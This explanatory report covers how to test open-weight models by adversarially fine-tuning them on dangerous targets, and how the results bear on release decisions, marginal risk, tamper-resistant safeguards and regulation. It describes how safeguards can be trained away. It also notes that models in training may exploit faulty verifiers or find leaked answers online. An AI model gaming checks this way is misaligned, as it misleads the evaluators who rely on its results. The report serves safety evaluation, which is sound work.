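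Casper and colleagues point out that the results of adversarial fine-tuning depend heavily on such settings, and that nobody yet knows which combinations an evaluator has to try. Trying at least two learning rates on every target would reduce the risk of mistaking a bad setting for a lack of ability. Evaluators can also use the training logs to help explain a failure. If the model's answers turn into repeated words, training has become unstable. If the rewards within nearly every group of attempts are identical, more of the same training won't help.

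### When every attempt fails

If every attempt earns the same reward, the evaluator has to add partial credit or train the model on easier tasks that require the same skills. OpenAI had three versions of each cyber range. One gave the model only the goal, another added a rough plan, and the third included part of the solution. OpenAI used them to measure how much help the model needed, but an evaluator could also train the model on graded versions of a task.

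But the adversary may not have the same help. A plan written by someone who has already solved the task contains information an outsider would lack. The evaluator should report successes that relied on such a plan separately from those that used only what an adversary could obtain or make.

A partial score that rises while full success stays at zero is a warning sign at this stage. It can mean that the model is collecting easy points without getting closer to full success, or that a breakthrough will come later, as in the Manufactoria experiments. The evaluator should therefore decide in advance how long to wait, and let a few randomly chosen runs continue for several times that long.

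### Checking the successes

An apparent success may come from a faulty verifier or from an answer that the model found online. To guard against the second problem, OpenAI used o3 before the cyber training to list websites that contained solutions to the challenges, and blocked them all. It also blocked any page that included the hidden answer and nearly all pages that named the challenge. For the biology tests with web search, a classifier flagged possible cheating and people reviewed the flagged attempts.

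The evaluator should check every success on a target again in a clean copy of the environment, preferably with a verifier the model did not encounter in training. Someone should also read the successful attempt. If the attempt succeeds only in the original environment, the model has probably exploited a fault. The evaluator then has to repair the verifier and repeat the run, because a model that was exploiting a fault may never have tried to solve the task properly.

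It would be a mistake to count runs with leaked answers as failures. Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) says that the company gave zero to attempts on one programming benchmark if the model had found the solution through web search. That rule is fair for comparing products because it keeps models from gaining by cheating, but in a safety test it could hide a real ability. Suppose an evaluator trains on 40 targets, finds leaked answers in ten of the runs and sees three real successes in the other 30. Scoring the ten as failures gives a success rate of 7.5%, while leaving them out gives 10%. Rerunning the ten without the leak is better than either.

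### From a curve to the adversary's budget

The evaluator can now plot the share of targets solved against the compute spent on each, with one curve for the frozen model and another for the trained one. The following invented results are for 40 programming puzzles:

| Spent on each puzzle | Solved by the frozen model | Solved by the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | 2 | 1 |
| $200 | 3 | 4 |
| $800 | 4 | 9 |

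At $50, training isn't worth the money, but at $800 the trained model solves more than twice as many puzzles as the untrained one. An evaluator who tested only the smallest budget would have wrongly concluded that training doesn't help. The sample is still small, and nine successes out of 40 are consistent with a true success rate from about 12% to 38%.

Suppose that the assumed adversary can spend $12,800 on each target, which is two more fourfold increases from $800. The trained model would solve 19 of the 40 puzzles if each increase adds five, as the last one did, but only nine if progress has already stopped. The evaluator can test this way of extrapolating on the data already collected. A straight line through the first two results predicts seven solved puzzles at $800, but the model solved nine, so a straight line may also be too low for $12,800.

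A better way to narrow the range is to choose some unsolved puzzles at random and spend the full budget on each. Eight such runs would cost about $100,000. This is especially important when every target has failed, because there is no trend to extrapolate. Forty failures at $800 each do not bound the success rate of longer runs, which might get past a plateau that the short ones never reached.

### What to report

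The report should give the result for each target at each budget, the number of failed runs, and the resources used to find the right settings. It should also describe the adversary and explain how the evaluator chose the targets. Readers need all of this to tell whether a score of zero came from a serious attempt. For each unsolved target, the report should give the likely cause and the evidence for it, such as a step the model never completed even with help.

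Following METR's criticism, the evaluator should set the thresholds before training begins and show them to someone outside the company. Outside reviewers should also see transcripts from the model the developer intends to release, and have enough time for their advice to change the experiments.

Testers have to keep some details private, including adapters that succeed on a dangerous target and the successful attempts themselves. OpenAI, for example, described its training only in general terms and did not release the trained weights. Reviewers can inspect the adapters and attempts under controlled access, while the public report gives the scores and costs.

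The results apply only to the version tested. Tse and colleagues recommend retesting the affected parts after any material change in the training data, later training, architecture, tools or form of release. If the developer trains the model further after the test, the evaluator should at least repeat the runs on the targets that came closest to success.

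## How the results should bear on a decision to release weights

The decision to publish the weights depends on these results, on how much harm adversaries could do if they succeeded, and on what they can already do with other models. A developer can publish weights later but can't withdraw them once they are out, so waiting has some value whenever better evidence is on its way.

### What each result supports

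Suppose the trained model succeeds on several targets for less than $50,000 each. Small criminal groups can afford that, so the developer should treat the capability as available to anyone who downloads the model, even if the released version refuses to help with such tasks. Publishing the weights is then hard to justify unless existing open models can do the same at a similar cost.

If the model succeeds at an attack only after $1 million of training, it matters whether the attack can be reused. A way into one company's network works only against that company, but an exploit for widely used software works against every computer that still has the flaw. Spread over 10,000 victims, $1 million comes to $100 each. The developer should also expect the price to fall as methods improve, so a result like this supports a release only if the attack would still be too expensive after a few years of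 progress.

If every target fails at every budget, the developer has evidence about adversaries with those budgets and today's methods, provided that training improved the control tasks and the verifier accepts correct solutions. Whether that evidence is enough depends on the harm a success would cause. If all forty targets fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 7%, and if 20 groups each attempted one target, the expected number of successes could be as high as 1.4. A developer might accept that if a success meant stolen customer records, but not if it meant thousands of deaths.

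A model's failure at a dangerous task after broad fine-tuning is more reassuring in some fields than in others. Adversaries can rarely train a model on a laboratory target, so if it still gives poor laboratory advice after serious broad fine-tuning, the most practical form of attack has failed. Failure on a security test is less reassuring, because an adversary could go on to train the model on the target itself.

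### Whether any capable model can be cleared

Training can sometimes enable a model to succeed at a task on which it previously scored zero. One might therefore conclude that a score of zero is never enough to justify release, and that no developer can responsibly publish the weights of a capable model.

No test can show that an attack will never succeed. However many attempts fail, the upper bound on the success rate never reaches zero, even if nobody can change the weights. If that bound had to be zero, nobody could release a weak model or offer a closed one to customers. Surgeons use the same bound and still adopt new treatments because they weigh the remaining risk against the benefit.

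It also treats all scores of zero alike. Training has a good chance of raising a zero when the adversary can copy the target, measure progress and make thousands of cheap attempts. Training adds little when the only feedback is an infrequent pass-or-fail result and nobody has suitable practice problems. An evaluator can find out which situation applies before spending anything on training.

The worry about test-time training is justified only for models that can already do most of the steps of an attack on software that an adversary can run offline. For these models, a score of zero with the weights held fixed is poor grounds for release. The most important test is to train the model on some targets, and a developer who has done this can clear the model for stated tasks against an adversary with a stated budget.

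### What a release adds to existing models

Critics of strict release rules reply that adversaries can already train other open models. If so, the relevant measure is marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what existing models and tools make possible. Absolute risk covers everything an adversary could do with the new model, including what they could do without it. Tse and colleagues accept that a model adds little risk if it only offers capabilities that are already cheap and accessible, but they note that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with that baseline.

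Thinking Machines approved Inkling for release on these grounds. It tested versions without refusals and gave four outside organisations early access. For example, FAR.AI tested the model's chemical, biological and cyber abilities, and Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage. None of the four found that Inkling would add meaningfully to the risk from existing open models. Thinking Machines says that matching existing models is "important but not sufficient", because a new model might be easier to use or customise. It also says its approach will have to change as its models get closer to the frontier.

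In a fair comparison, the evaluator gives the older model the same training as the new one. If the evaluator trains only the new model, some of the apparent marginal risk will come from the training. If the evaluator trains neither, the comparison will miss any difference in how well the two respond to it. A closed model is a poor baseline because outsiders usually can't train it freely on a target, even though it may match the new model's score on a standard test.

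Small differences are also hard to measure. Suppose that, with $800 of training per puzzle, an existing model solves 9 of 40 programming puzzles and the new model solves 11 of another 40. The difference is 5 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 19 points. Cutting the margin to 5 points would take about 570 puzzles for each model and cost more than $900,000 in total. Giving both models the same puzzles would usually reduce the number needed. A small test that finds no clear difference does not show that the models are equally dangerous.

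A more basic problem with marginal risk is that each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Scores on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks, show how quickly that baseline can rise. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, gives scores of 24.4 for GLM-5.2, 32.2 for Kimi K3 and 54.4 for GLM-5.3. Their developers announced the models in June, July and August 2026, respectively. A developer who compared the 32-point model only with the 24-point model before it might have called the increase modest, but the best score among these models more than doubled in two months.

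Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to review the cumulative trend from time to time and ask whether the threshold for release should change. A simple way to do this would be to report how each new model compares with both the latest competitor and a fixed baseline, such as the best open model of January 2026. Together, these comparisons would show the marginal difference made by the new release and the cumulative change across all releases since the baseline.

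### Defenders and deterrence by cost

Defenders can use the same methods. A software company can train a model on its own program to find and repair flaws before an attacker finds them. Z.ai worked with Chinese security teams that ran its models on real software. *GLM-5.3* reports that, after expert review, the teams' findings came to 2,436 flaws in 269 projects, the oldest dating back about 40 years. Thinking Machines mentions that the winners of the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the American defence research agency DARPA, had fine-tuned a model to find and fix flaws.

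Open weights can help defenders in ways a closed model can't, because a company that holds the weights does not have to convince a provider that its work is legitimate. Axios reported that Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in to its own systems because the guardrails on leading American models had got in the way.

But attackers benefit too. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) quotes a warning that someone who runs GLM-5.2 on their own computer can "fine-tune it against their specific targets". In August, Axios reported that researchers at the company Dream had found open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. Even after defenders find and repair a flaw, they have to persuade everyone to install the repair, because an attacker can still exploit the flaw on any computer that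 hasn't been updated.

Defenders can also get much of the benefit before the weights are public. A developer can give them early access to a hosted model, or let them fine-tune it through a service that can monitor for abuse and cut off users. Thinking Machines, which sells such a service, argues that fine-tuning through a service is riskier than letting people only run a model but less risky than publishing the weights. The benefits to defenders are therefore a better argument for giving them a head start than for releasing a model to everyone at once. The argument is weaker in biology, where discovering a danger doesn't usually lead to a quick fix.

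The cost of training still deters some adversaries. In a joint British and American test, Kimi K3 completed an attack on a simulated company network in one of ten attempts. At that rate, a batch of 16 attempts would contain at least one success about 81% of the time, so someone with a copy of the simulated network could start ordinary reinforcement learning at once. But each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens. At the hosted prices for a Kimi model of the same size, a batch could cost tens of thousands of dollars, and training takes many batches.

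That cost would deter a lone criminal, but perhaps not a state or a large ransomware group. Some of the other costs are also falling. Building practice environments and verifiers used to take a lot of expert work, but *GLM-5.3* describes how Z.ai now generates many of them automatically for programming tasks, though people still do a meaningful part of the work. A developer can rely on cost as a deterrent when the likely adversaries are poor or have little to gain from any one target, but should not assume that costs will stay this high.

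### Why the threshold may be lower for open weights

Concordia AI and Z.ai argue in their 2026 framework that a level of capability that is acceptable in a closed model may be too dangerous in an open one, because a closed model's developer can stop some of the misuse. Suppose 1,000 people try to misuse a closed model and its developer blocks 90% of them, leaving 100 who can use it for harm. If the developer released the weights, all 1,000 could, so the model would have to be a tenth as likely to help each of them for the expected harm to stay the same.

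The better the closed model's safeguards work, the lower the threshold should be. If the provider blocks only 20% of the misuse, the open model needs to be only 20% less likely to help. Tse and colleagues acknowledge that closed models' safeguards are less effective in practice than in principle, because customers can sometimes override them through a hosted fine-tuning service.

Their framework bases the threshold on four factors. Three determine how much risk a release creates: the conditions in which people run the model, the range of people who might misuse it, and the most that a well-resourced group could get out of the weights. The fourth is society's resilience, which includes how quickly organisations repair their software and whether companies that make DNA check what their customers order. A model crosses the threshold when the risk exceeds what society can absorb. A model that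 is too dangerous to release now could therefore become acceptable once defences improve.

The result puts a model in one of three zones. The framework doesn't assign training budgets to these zones, so the last column of this table is one possible interpretation.

| Zone | Recommended treatment | Test results that might fit |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Publish the weights with documentation, and follow reports of their effects | No success within the assumed budgets, or no more than existing open models achieve with the same training |
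| Yellow | Restrict or stage access, for example through a hosted service or to approved researchers | Success only at a large budget, or results too uncertain to compare with existing models |
| Red | Suspend the release and evaluate again | Success at a small budget on a task that could do severe harm |

The yellow zone's restrictions stop working when the weights become public. A staged release that ends in full release therefore only postpones the harm unless the model qualifies for the green zone by the final stage. The model can qualify if defenders repair the flaws it finds, or if further testing shows that the risk is lower than the developer feared.

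Tse and colleagues also leave the threshold to a "holistic judgment", so two developers with identical test results could put their models in different zones. METR criticised OpenAI for the same vagueness. Z.ai helped write the framework and benefits from releasing models, which is another reason for developers to commit to numerical thresholds before testing.

### How developers released their models in 2026

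The framework uses Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3 as an example of staging. Z.ai had expected cyber training to improve the model's abilities somewhat, but was surprised by how quickly they kept growing, according to its page on the model, *GLM-5.3*. The model began to plan complete attacks instead of only spotting separate flaws. On ExploitGym, a set of 869 attack-development tasks, it completed 130 within six hours, compared with 39 for GLM-5.2.

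On 14 August, Z.ai announced that it would hold back the weights for about two weeks while it finished its security assessments and strengthened the safeguards. Access would at first be limited to selected partners. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that the most sensitive cyber functions would be open only to verified users. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told them that he knew of no Chinese lab that had previously given safety as its public reason for delaying a release of weights.

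Z.ai then published the weights. Its model card, *GLM-5.3*, later showed about 410,000 downloads in a month and three fine-tuned versions by other users. The download does not include the checks on users or the filters on requests. According to Axios, the company conceded that it would be unable to control how people changed or used the model.

The delay was useful if it let defenders find and repair flaws first, but two weeks is a short time to repair flaws in hundreds of projects. What the assessment contributed to the decision is also unclear, because Z.ai's page and model card give detailed cyber scores but not the safety assessment's findings or whether anyone tried adversarial fine-tuning. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's temporary restrictions with those of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their most capable cyber models.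 It also reports that Z.ai released the weights of a smaller model, GLM-5.3 Flash, under the permissive MIT licence.

GLM-5.2 was released on 16 June, and CAISI finished assessing it on 8 July, so the assessment could inform people using the model but not the decision to release it. According to AISI, the best open model was then four to seven months behind the closed frontier on cyber tasks, compared with six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

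For Kimi K3, the outside assessment came out shortly before the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) was published on 23 July, four days before the last date Moonshot had given for releasing them. UK AISI and CAISI ran only some of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model. Kimi K3 succeeded in one of ten attempts on the simulated network, which had no defenders and a deliberate way in. On ExploitBench, it failed in all 41 samples to achieve arbitrary code execution, the test's most serious outcome, in which the attacker can make the target run any program. The best closed models achieved this in 20 of 41 samples on average.

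This zero raises the same problem as the others. Even if the 41 tasks were a random sample of similar tasks, failing all of them would be consistent with an average success rate of up to 7%. The assessment also reports no adversarial fine-tuning. ExploitBench records how far each attempt gets, and Kimi K3 completed some of the earlier stages, so someone training it could have rewarded partial progress. This doesn't show that training would have succeeded, but the institutes tested Kimi K3 as it was, and four days was too short to find out what it could do after further training.

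Moonshot went ahead with the release. According to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, the licence requires some large businesses to sign a separate agreement or display Moonshot's branding. Those conditions don't apply to internal use, and a criminal would ignore them.

Most earlier releases had involved even less testing designed for open weights. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) proposes four evaluation practices suited to the particular risks of open models, and checks 37 families of open models released between January 2025 and April 2026 against them. One family met all four, and most met none.

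### Safeguards that an adversary has to train away

A developer could also try to make the weights themselves harder to misuse. Because an adversary can keep training them, reporting how much training such a safeguard withstands is more useful than saying only that it works.

The best-known claim of this kind comes from *Deep Ignorance*, in which O'Brien and colleagues tested models trained without documents on dangerous biology. The filtered 6.9-billion-parameter models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of such documents, over ten times more than earlier defences added after training could withstand, and filtering did not harm their other abilities. Filtering is hard to undo because the model never learned the material, so a few steps of training cannot recover it.

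The 300 million tokens of training in the *Deep Ignorance* test would cost only $27 to $120 at the prices Huynh gives for a model of about that size. The main obstacle is collecting the text, which takes access and expertise. Steps are also a poor measure of how much training a model can withstand, because a step can contain any amount of text. The test's 10,000 steps averaged 30,000 tokens each. A TTT-Discover run has only 50 steps but processes about 486 million tokens, more than the entire test, so a model that withstands 10,000 steps as small as the test's might still fail after 50 larger ones.

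Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering training data can build durable safeguards when developers remove a whole scientific field, but not when they remove niche topics or try to prevent simpler tendencies such as toxic language. OpenAI's filter made little difference to gpt-oss. In computer security, much of the same material teaches both attack and defence, and it is unclear whether a developer could remove one without the other. Tse and colleagues note that a filtered model can also use dangerous information from its prompt or a search tool.

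Tamper-resistant training adds a defence to a model that has already been trained. In one common approach, the developer repeatedly simulates an adversary's fine-tuning and adjusts the weights so that these attacks make little progress. This is meant to make removing the safeguard almost as expensive as training a new model, but no method has come close to guaranteeing that. Casper and colleagues write that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make the process onerous.

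Tests of a defence can easily overstate how hard it is to remove, because its inventors usually choose the attacks. A model might resist thousands of training steps at one learning rate and fail quickly at another. Tse and colleagues describe unlearning methods that other researchers broke by fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples. *TamperBench* (2026) tries to make such tests fairer by searching for the best attack settings separately for each of 21 open-weight models. A developer who claims that a safeguard withstands a certain amount of training should first let attackers adjust their methods to the model in the same way.

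It seems no one has published a test of whether either kind of safeguard slows training on a single target. O'Brien and colleagues trained their models on text about a whole field and measured what the models learned, whereas an adversary with one target trains the model on its own attempts.

Filtering could still help by making a first success take more attempts. If it cut the success rate from 1 in 1,000 attempts to 1 in 100,000, then at two cents an attempt, the expected cost of a first success would rise from $20 to $2,000. Filtering would help less if the adversary could reward partial progress or put the missing facts in the prompt. Tamper-resistant training might do nothing if the target task looks like ordinary programming, because the developer would have no reason to make the model resist learning that.

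Researchers could test data filtering safely by training two small models, one without any examples of a particular programming language, and then training each on single puzzles in that language. The ratio of the amounts of training the two models need before their first success would show how much protection the filtering gives. Until someone runs this test, a developer shouldn't count these safeguards as a reason to raise the release threshold for tasks that an adversary can train on directly.

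### Laws on releasing weights

The most relevant law in force is the European Union's AI Act. The Act and its Code of Practice require developers of the most powerful models to evaluate them, test them adversarially, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyber attacks. Tse and colleagues note that these requirements also apply to models with open licences. The law does not set a test score above which a developer may not publish the weights.

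It also leaves room for argument about how much testing a developer must pay for. EU law requires official demands to be proportionate, so a regulator should not require a burdensome evaluation if a lighter one is equally effective. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) recommends that researchers document both the burden and the effectiveness of their tests so that regulators can compare them. A developer could object to a $1 million adversarial training test unless there is evidence that it reveals dangers a cheaper test would miss.

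Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required the largest developers to publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model, but it does not make release conditional on a test result. The vetoed SB 1047 would have made developers responsible for some versions of their models that other people had fine-tuned. In August 2026, Axios reported that the Trump administration appeared to be considering ways to regulate open models. China's national cybersecurity standards committee recommends that developers and open-source communities agree on prohibited uses and tell users about the risks.

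Responsibility for modified models is still unsettled. Under the EU's rules, anyone who modifies a model in a way that significantly changes its capabilities or risks takes on the legal duties of a developer. That may work for a company that sells a fine-tuned product, but it does little about an adversary who trains an adapter in private. Tse and colleagues treat responsibility for the resulting harm as an open question.
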